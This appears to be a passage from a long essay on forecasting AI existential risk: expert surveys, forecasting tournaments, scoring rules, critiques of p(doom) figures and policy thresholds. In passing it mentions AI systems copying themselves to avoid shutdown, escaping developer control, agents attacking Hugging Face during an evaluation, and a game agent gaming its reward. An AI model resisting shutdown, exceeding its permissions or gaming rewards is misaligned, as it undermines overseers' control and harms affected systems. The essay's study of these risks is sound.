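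Later rounds also asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This question has no deadline, and it counts disempowerment as well as extinction, so a respondent's 10% could refer entirely to scenarios in which everyone survives under the permanent control of machines.

| Survey taken | Researchers | Outcome | Median | Mean |
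|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | "Extremely bad" long-run effect | 5% | – |
| 2022 | 738 | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% | – |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | Extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 18.3% |

AI Impacts published the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The answers were 21 months old by then and predate the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

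The median doubled between the last two rounds, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer with round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few change their minds. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the latest results, reports that 51% of respondents gave at least 10% across all three versions of the question. The median therefore only just reached 10%. The mean is much higher than the median because about a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more.

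Researchers have changed their estimates of timing much more than their estimates of catastrophe. In 2016 they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, and by the end of 2024 that date had moved to 2042. If their estimates of catastrophe depended mainly on how soon such machines would arrive, one might expect those estimates to have moved further too, although answers to a question with no deadline depend less on timing.

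### What the wording changes

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a 2023 AI Impacts survey that gave each participant one of three versions of the extinction question. The general version had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median unchanged and lowered the mean to 14.4%. The third version, about catastrophe from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", had a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%.

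The third result is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than catastrophe from AI in general. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group's answers are inconsistent. The more vivid description seems to have raised the estimate, and the difference between the medians is as large as the change from 2023 to 2024.

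Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaint that merely asking about extinction promotes the idea. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that four versions of the question, including the one about an "extremely bad" outcome, got similar answers. The share of researchers who gave a probability of at least 10% in 2023 ranged from 38% to 51% across the versions. That is reasonable evidence that the result doesn't depend on the wording of one version. But all four versions asked for a percentage, and the answer format can affect responses far more than the wording.

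In surveys of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% when people gave a percentage. When they gave odds of one in some number, after seeing examples of rare events, the median was one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Both formats influence the answers, since people rarely write 0.001% in a box that asks for a percentage, and a list of rare events suggests that the answer should be small. AI researchers are probably more used to probabilities than the public, but a commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* suspected that some of them also put 5% to mean "small chance, don't know".

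The same problem affects forecasts of dates. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2042, and a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated by 2098. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and Portfolio says the survey's authors can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

Even when a forecasting question is clear, its results can be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts about AI. One question asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, and the institute's report at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. These are different because someone could be certain that rapid progress won't happen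 and still expect 23% of the panel to say that it had. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the report after criticism in which titotal, who had earlier criticised the *AI 2027* model in detail, played an important part.

### Who answers

For the latest survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, a response rate of about 10%, compared with 15% in 2023. It then removed people it had invited by mistake. If worried researchers are more likely to reply, the results overstate how worried the field is.

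Paul Christiano suggested a way to estimate the size of this effect in the discussion of the 2023 survey. Suppose that researchers who put the risk at 10% or more are three times as likely to answer as the others. They made up 51% of respondents in the latest survey, so their share of everyone invited would be

(51/3) ÷ (51/3 + 49) ≈ 26%

The median would then be below 10%, but a quarter of the field would still see a substantial risk. The threefold figure is an assumption. Without an assumption of this kind, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 95%, because 90% of people did not respond.

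Grace reports that 95% of participants reached the last question, which suggests a smaller bias, because few of them can have given up when they saw what the survey was about. Bias could also run the other way. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts takes its list from.

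The choice of respondents affects the estimates more than any of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, asked a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event, about three times the mean among researchers in 2023. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who choose to spend their time on a risk usually think it is large, and they may also know more about it.

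It is unclear who counts as an expert on AI catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many highly skilled AI experts have had little exposure to the main concepts of AI safety. A researcher can know a lot about training neural networks without having thought much about whether a system might hide its aims. But people who have studied the arguments for AI risk closely are often those who found them convincing to begin with.

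### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to try to overcome this difficulty. Bridget Williams, in a post written with the institute, counts 80 of the 169 participants as experts and 89 as superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. The experts specialised in different risks, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

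In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the organisers, explains that a "catastrophe" had to kill at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people were left. Permanent disempowerment without mass death counted as neither, although it counts in the AI Impacts surveys. The table gives the medians for risks from AI.

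| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

For extinction from any cause by 2100, the whole group of experts gave 6% and the superforecasters 1%.

The organisers wanted to know whether these gaps would close. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in mixed teams, exchanged written arguments and updated their forecasts, with prizes for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. A correct forecast of extinction could never be rewarded, so for the distant questions the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. This encourages participants to understand other people's views, but it rewards agreement with the group even when the group is wrong.

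Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the tournament's plan to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to reach good shared predictions. But after four months of argument, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

Selection partly explains why the experts and superforecasters disagreed. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the movement has long been concerned about AI. This doesn't show which group was right. Some people may have joined the movement because they already thought the risk was high, and others may have raised their estimates after joining.

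### Why argument didn't settle it

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed even more strongly about AI risk. The eleven "concerned" participants were all experts, and the eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover.

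The two groups probably didn't disagree because they misunderstood each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The definition of catastrophe wasn't the main cause either. When the institute asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group gave a median probability of 32% and the sceptics 1%.

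The participants then looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's mind, which are called cruxes. One example was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But one of the best cruxes they found was expected to narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point, so the two sides could still disagree almost as much in 2030.

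The two groups also agreed on much of the technology, and both put the chance that AI would surpass humans in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at about 90%. When the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of harms, including major falls in population and very low well-being, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of their disagreement was about how quickly a catastrophe could follow from powerful AI, and whether people would have time to prevent it.

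This reflected a disagreement about method. The concerned participants were generally more willing to rely on a theoretical argument with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for forecasting, and started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The disagreement was reasonable, but neither group had a tested theory that could settle it.

### How to score a probability

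*Calibration* is the agreement between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

A *scoring rule* turns each forecast and its outcome into a number. One of the most common is the Brier score, for which lower is better:

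Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance. If it happens, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If it doesn't, the score is 0.2² = 0.04. When the forecaster really believes the chance is 20%, the score they should expect is

0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16

They could expect a score of 0.25 if they claimed 50% and 0.20 if they claimed the event was impossible, both worse than the score they could expect for an honest answer. A rule is called *proper* if forecasters can expect their best score by giving their true beliefs, and the Brier score is proper. Forecasters who know more can also expect better scores. In the rainy town, the person who always says 30% averages 0.21, while someone who knew the weather in advance would score zero.

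None of this helps much with forecasts of extinction. If humanity survives AI until 2100, the AI experts' 3% will score 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38% will score about 0.00001. The superforecasters' score will be better, but such a small difference would give little reason to believe they understood the risk. Forecasters therefore have to be judged on other questions, in the hope that skill at those carries over to questions about extinction.

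### How the panels did on AI progress

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that, overall, experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI systems achieved.

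| Result by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' Olympiad figure scores 0.84 as a single forecast, and the superforecasters' scores 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

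The experts worried more about AI and were less surprised by its progress, but this is weak evidence that they are also closer to the truth about extinction. There are only four results, and they are not independent, because all of them depended on how quickly language models would improve. Faster progress also does not by itself make extinction likely, although the superforecasters did think the two were connected. In 2022 they more than quadrupled their estimates of extinction when told to assume that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. But quadrupling their original 0.38% gives about 1.5%, which is still only half the AI experts' figure.

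The institute also compared individuals and found no meaningful relationship between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk. Someone who wants to defer to the most accurate forecasters will therefore find that they disagree about extinction. Accuracy on questions that resolve in three years also might not carry over to forecasts for 2100, and none of the 38 questions involved anything like machines taking over the society that built them.

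### Slow and rapid progress in the 2026 panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) should eventually provide a longer record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who answer new questions every month. Arvind Narayanan, a critic of p(doom) estimates, is a co-author. Most of the questions concern outcomes that people will be able to check, such as how much electricity AI uses.

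In May and June 2026 the panel forecast the risk of an AI catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimates under two scenarios for 2030, a slow one in which AI is only a capable assistant and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

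| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures roughly correspond to the two conditional probabilities in the formula for p(doom) at the start, with rapid progress in place of a takeoff. The median expert thinks rapid progress would make a catastrophe this century five times as likely. But even if rapid progress were certain, the probability of such a catastrophe would be only 10% on these figures. That is slightly below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress, but the two panels were chosen differently, so the difference doesn't show that experts became less worried.

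Experts and superforecasters disagree much less about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance. In their written reasons, panellists agreed that rapid progress would leave less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would prompt governments to act before 10% of humanity died.

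Broad definitions of severity can obscure the difference between severe harm and extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, measured severity by financial losses and damage to rights and democracy as well as physical harm. A high chance of severe harm in that study is therefore compatible with a very low chance of extinction.

Beliefs about AI in general are still changing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* followed the same experts from LEAP's first wave to its eighth. The share who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. This is good evidence about what informed people believe and how fast they are changing their minds, but it can't show that their probabilities of catastrophe follow from a tested theory.

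In its first survey, in 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Half put the chance at 40% or less, and only 29% put it above 60%. The researchers had no shared theory of takeoff, yet the median probability they gave for an outcome as bad as extinction was already 5%.

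## Whether subjective probabilities should count as evidence

Researchers can agree on a figure like 5% without sharing any theory that implies it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should give such figures almost no weight. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in July 2024, they consider the ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic: from past cases, from a theory, or from judgement backed by a track record. They conclude that none of these works for extinction caused by AI.

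*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, records two sceptical speakers who think a valid probability requires earlier occurrences and a known mechanism, and therefore that nobody can legitimately give one for AI doom. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, largely agree with Scott Alexander that a unique event can have a probability, and they don't mind academics or companies forecasting extinction. They object that current estimates of extinction risk from AI have no good basis and that governments might act on them.

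### Past cases

To estimate a probability from past cases, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, a set of earlier events similar enough to the one in question. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there is never one correct choice. They quote Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, on the possibility that Greece would leave the eurozone, which looked unprecedented in 2015 but also belonged to broader classes such as failed negotiations. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that cause mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps to estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

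A reader's comment on the newsletter AI as Normal Technology suggests using encounters between societies with unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs, as another reference class. That comparison is at least about power, but it assumes that AI will be a separate party with its own interests, which is much of what people disagree about.

Defenders of forecasting reply that governments have to plan for other events with hardly any precedents. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, yet officials have to judge which actions would make their use more likely. Forecasts of singular events can also be informative. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus raised its probability of an invasion before 2023 from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still arguing that Russia wouldn't invade.

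This is a good answer to anyone who thinks unusual events cannot be forecast, but it is less effective against Narayanan and Kapoor, who treat uniqueness as a matter of degree. Countries have often invaded their neighbours, and forecasters could follow the Russian build-up in the news. Forecasters of AI extinction have worse comparisons and much less to observe.

### Theory

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it partly does for asteroid impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters have used the computing power of the human brain to estimate how much AGI would need, but they have to guess the brain's computing power, and the result has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AGI.

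They also argue that forecasters would have to guess even with a good model, because no model can calculate the probability that it is wrong. No model can, but the same limit applies to the safety arguments for the Large Hadron Collider, which were much better than guesses. The important question is how much of the final estimate depends on judgement, and for AI extinction nearly all of it does.

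Even a tested theory of takeoff speed wouldn't explain how small misalignments, in which an AI system's aims differ slightly from what people intended, could grow into a loss of control. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, includes a familiar example of misalignment, in which a program in a boat-racing game learned to circle the same targets for points instead of finishing the race.

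The growth equations describe how capability compounds, but they include no mechanism that would make errors in a system's goals compound too. Carlsmith's fifth premise covers this step, but his 40% is a judgement and doesn't come from a model of how failures spread. A proper model would need to include the number of further failures each failure causes before people correct it, much as physicists use k for the number of further fissions each fission causes in a chain reaction.

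Real incidents might eventually provide data for such a model. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. Platformer reports that three outside researchers spent six days investigating how the agents had coordinated. The attack shows that misbehaviour in a test can involve many agents and reach real systems. But one incident doesn't give a growth rate or show that growth would continue after people intervened. This lack of data isn't evidence of safety either, because the growth equations don't show that people would keep control.

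### Judgement and track records

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a judgement still needs grounds, and that relying on it only spares the forecaster from explaining them. Some people who give numbers would agree. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts p(doom) at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI's dangers, accepts that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom).

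The spread of estimates supports this view. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more. A quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero for Narayanan and Kapoor to read from the graph. These estimates differ by a factor of at least a hundred, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

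A good record on other questions may not make a forecast of doom credible. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that accuracy on rare events barely affects a forecaster's average score. Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. F is better, but only on events with a probability below 1%. If F and G forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates the probability of rare events.

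Those numbers are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would be about events with a true chance below 1%.

Large errors are even easier to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real chance is one in a million. If 1% were right, about three should happen, and there would be only a 5% chance that none did. With several hundred suitable questions, researchers could therefore catch a forecaster who greatly exaggerates small risks, but they couldn't be sure that the forecaster makes the same mistake about AI.

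### Why the estimates vary so much

The critic titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes much of the spread in estimates to how people make up numbers. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows 20 billion is too high and a few thousand is too low. A small probability has no such limits, so someone with no feel for the difference between one in a thousand and one in a billion can be wrong by a factor of a million. The way a question is asked can then have a huge effect on the answer, as the Forecasting Research Institute found when it asked the public for odds instead of percentages.

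Modesty can also mislead people, because not knowing much about an event doesn't make it likely. titotal imagines a friend who knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The friend puts the chance at 5%. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so the friend's answer is about 700 times too high.

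Good data may not help estimate the probability of an event far outside their range. Researchers who studied more than 13,000 terrorist attacks found a regular relationship between how deadly attacks were and how often they happened. Extending that relationship to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism within 50 years. But the death tolls in the data differ by a factor of about a thousand, and extinction would require an attack ten million times deadlier than the largest of them. If the trend curved slightly downwards, the estimate could be a thousand times lower.

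Breaking a forecast into steps can fail too. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. titotal thinks Silver probably overlooked the connections between the stages, which is also a danger in multi-step estimates of AI risk.

People also copy each other, so a prominent thinker's guess of 5% can become the moderate position without any new evidence. When that happens, agreement is a poor guide to accuracy. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment that asked 241 AI models the AI Impacts survey question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, while human researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their answers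 are far from 241 independent opinions.

titotal concludes that such estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. The article gives good reasons to distrust any single estimate, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. Some of the biases it lists push estimates down, such as the tendency to expect the future to resemble the present.

### Acting without a number

The philosophical case for subjective probability starts from the fact that people have to act. Frank Ramsey, in an essay written in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti, in the 1930s, measured a person's degree of belief by the odds at which they would bet. Ordinary decisions are a kind of bet. A government that leaves AI unregulated is acting as if the risk is too small to justify regulation, even if no official states a probability.

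Ramsey and de Finetti also showed why these odds should follow the rules of probability. Suppose someone will sell you two tickets. One costs 10p and pays £1 if a law passes, and the other costs 80p and pays £1 if it doesn't. If you buy both, you pay 90p and are certain to collect £1. If the prices added up to more than £1, you could make a certain profit by selling both tickets to that person instead. The person can avoid a certain loss only if the prices add up to exactly £1, just as the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Philosophers call odds *coherent* if no set of bets guarantees a loss for the person offering them.

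Checking probabilities for consistency can expose mistakes that would stay hidden if the same beliefs were expressed in words. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. They also see a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and say that such an attack would raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These numbers can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is one in 100,000, which is ten times the original estimate.

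Coherent odds don't have to be accurate or shared. One person can put the chance of extinction at 0.01% and another at 90%, and both can be coherent. Bayesians, who treat probabilities as beliefs to be updated, expect evidence to bring people closer together, but this can take a long time. Suppose two people start at 1% and 50%, and each new piece of evidence is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. After one piece they are at 2% and 67%. It takes ten independent pieces to bring them to 91% and 99.9%. In the debate about AI, people often disagree about what the evidence means as well.

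*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) points out that a subjective probability depends on what the assessor knows. The probability is therefore evidence about AI only if that knowledge is relevant, and other people need some reason to think it is.

### Why extinction is a special case

Bets are a poor measure of belief in extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings. One solution is for the optimist to pay first, for example by giving the pessimist £100 today in return for £200 in ten years if humanity is still here. At 5% interest, the repayment is worth about £123 today, so the pessimist should accept only if they put the chance of extinction above about 19%. But someone who badly needs £100 might accept with a much lower estimate, so the bet wouldn't reveal what they believed.

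Surviving the century would be only weak evidence for a low estimate of extinction risk over a high one. If you think 10% and 0.1% are equally credible estimates of the chance of extinction this century, and humanity reaches 2100, you should then give the 10% estimate 47% of your confidence and the 0.1% estimate 53%. Extinction would be strong evidence for the higher estimate, but nobody would be left to learn from it. Humanity's survival so far is also weak evidence, as in the collider debate.

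Forecasts of earlier events can fill part of this gap. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting milestones, such as AI's effects on the economy, because someone who has predicted several of them well may also predict the next one well. But milestones that are both clear and important are hard to find. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity as success in graduate exams.

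A milestone is more useful if forecasters say in advance how it would change their estimate of extinction. For example, someone might put the risk at 10% today, and say it would become 15% if an AI escaped its developers' control for a week by 2028, and 8% if none did. Those numbers imply about a 29% chance of an escape, since that is the only chance for which the weighted average of 15% and 8% is 10%. Other people could score that forecast in 2028, but they still couldn't check whether 15% was the right estimate after an escape. Good milestones are hard to find, as the 2023 adversarial collaboration showed.

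### What a government may act on

Narayanan and Kapoor hold governments to a higher standard than private forecasters. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government restricts open AI models, which anyone can download and run, it has to justify the restriction to the people and companies that benefit from them, and it can't do that with an expert's unexplained 10% estimate of the probability of doom.

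The principle is attractive, but it favours inaction less clearly than they suggest. If AI is dangerous, the companies that build it impose a risk on people who can reasonably reject the belief that it is safe. One comment on AI as Normal Technology gives the example of a spaceship full of giant aliens landing on Earth. Nobody would have the data to estimate the danger, but people would still expect the government to keep the aliens away from the public until it understood them better.

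Aryeh Englander, a researcher on the MTAIR project, objected more directly in a comment on the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil. If forecasts are so unreliable, he asked, how can Narayanan and Kapoor be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk? They want policies that would be helpful even if the risk is negligible, and Englander thinks policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. The essay's partial answer is that the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict freedom. That may be a good reason for a government to hesitate, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

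Narayanan and Kapoor don't seem to have changed their minds. Their 2025 essay repeats the argument, and *At a glance*, a guide to their work with entries up to August 2026, still lists the 2024 essay among their foundational pieces. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview with Mounk, Narayanan included existential threats among "valid things to worry about" and welcomed research on them, but he expected AI's major effects to take decades. The 2025 essay does put more emphasis on policies that would do no harm if their main assumptions turned out to be wrong, which partly answers Englander's objection.

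### When the number changes the decision

Whether an official needs a precise probability depends on the decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the standard formula for expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the average loss if it happens. If a policy removes a fraction f of the risk, it is worth its cost when

probability × f × loss > cost

This example uses invented figures and a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, about a tenth of the world's population, to avoid putting a price on humanity's whole future. A government will pay up to $1 million to save a life and has two options. Safety tests and reporting rules would cost $10 billion and remove 1% of the risk. A long worldwide halt to AI development would cost $20 trillion and remove half of it.

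| Policy | Cost per life saved if the risk is 1% | Cost per life saved if the risk is 10% | Worth it if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and reporting rules | $125,000 | $12,500 | 0.125% |
| Worldwide halt | $5 million | $500,000 | 5% |

The tests and reporting rules are worth adopting whether the probability is 1% or 10%, so officials who disagree by a factor of ten can still agree on them. To decide on the halt, they would have to address that disagreement, because the halt is worth it at 10% but not at 1%.

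The answer also depends on how well a policy works. If the halt removed only a tenth of the risk, it would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 25%. If it increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions to do, no probability would justify it. And if extinction counts as infinitely bad, any reduction in the risk justifies any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God however unlikely God is, because the possible reward is infinite.

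A single p(doom) often doesn't specify which policies it assumes. Another comment on AI as Normal Technology gives the example of an asteroid that people would certainly deflect. The risk of extinction would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection. The commenter thinks this makes probabilities useless for AI, because companies already try to make their products controllable and there is no clear case without precautions to compare against. That conclusion goes too far, because a forecaster can give one probability with a policy and another without it, and the decision about the policy depends on the difference.

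Forecasters who are very unsure can state their view more honestly with a range than with a single figure, and a range is sometimes precise enough to act on. In the example, a range of 6% to 40% supports the halt, a range of 0.5% to 4% counts against it, and a range of 1% to 20% doesn't settle the question. But the ends of a range are judgements too, and a cautious forecaster may make the range so wide that it can't guide any difficult decision.

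Another approach is to choose policies that would help whatever the probability is. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measures such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. People with very different estimates could support these. But they admit that some policies would help in one future and do harm in another. Open models could prevent a few companies from gaining too much power if AI is a normal technology, but could also release a superintelligence that nobody can control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting open models cautiously and being ready to change course. That is sensible if uncontrollable AI is very unlikely, but reckless if its probability is 30%, so their recommendation depends on a probability even though they don't state one.

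People can also argue about the risk without numbers. The reasons in a written argument are easier to criticise, and the argument doesn't suggest precision that nobody has. People can misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which Narayanan and Kapoor say bewildered experts. But words can be even less clear. In one experiment, 23 NATO officers gave very different percentages for the same phrases about likelihood. "Extremely unlikely" could mean 2%, which would justify the tests and reporting rules in the example, or 0.0001%, which wouldn't.

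## What formal models do to make a risk believable

A forecast given in words or as a percentage may not explain why the forecaster believes it. A formal model should help, because anyone can read its assumptions and change them. In 2023 Tyler Cowen complained that the people who warned of AI catastrophe had never built such a model.

### What Cowen asked for

In *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself*, an April 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen asked for a refereed paper, published in a leading scientific journal, that used "a formal model or calibration of some sort" and concluded that the risk from AGI is fairly high. (In economics, calibration means choosing a model's parameter values from data.) If the top journals proved unfair, he suggested putting the paper and the referees' reports online and then trying a lesser journal.

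He had looked for such a paper and not found one. GPT-4 suggested a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which has no such model, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which isn't a refereed article. The well-informed people he asked had nothing better. He thought that if the chance of catastrophe were 99%, 80% or even 30%, somebody should be able to model its basic mechanics. He accepted that the claims might be true anyway, but he asked young readers to consider what they would infer if any other field lacked such a model.

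Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection would probably favour AIs over people, and put the probability of doom above 80%. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen asked which model supported that figure. He wanted one that allowed for people choosing AIs that please them, at least at first, and for contracts that reward an AI for good work, as employers' contracts do for staff. He was asking for a model of incentives, so multiplying subjective probabilities together would probably not have satisfied him.

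In May 2023, Tyler Cowen repeated his challenge to develop a mathematical model of AI risk on the podcast EconTalk. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes him as saying that COVID and climate change both have many models that people can inspect and that are "tested against data", whereas twenty years of serious discussion of AI risk had not produced one. According to the episode summary he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he thought the worriers were too willing to give the state more power because of an uncertain risk.

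### What people offered him

*Where's the foom?* lists three papers that people suggested in reply to Cowen's claim that there was "not a single model": Carlsmith's report, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Carlsmith's report comes closest to a model because it calculates a probability, but all its inputs are judgements. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) had described software for combining estimates on disputed questions ten months before Cowen's post, so his claim was an exaggeration, although nobody had tested any of this work against data.

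*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the later software version of Carlsmith's argument, illustrates the worry about false precision. The software gives the median of the expert reviewers' results as 9.15%, but the second decimal place adds nothing when the distribution fitted to their answers puts about one expert in ten above 17%. Its builders acknowledge that two AI experts might answer the same question with 15% and 80%, a gap that would be unusual between two meteorologists. They display the whole spread because they doubt that a decision based on an average of such answers would be credible.

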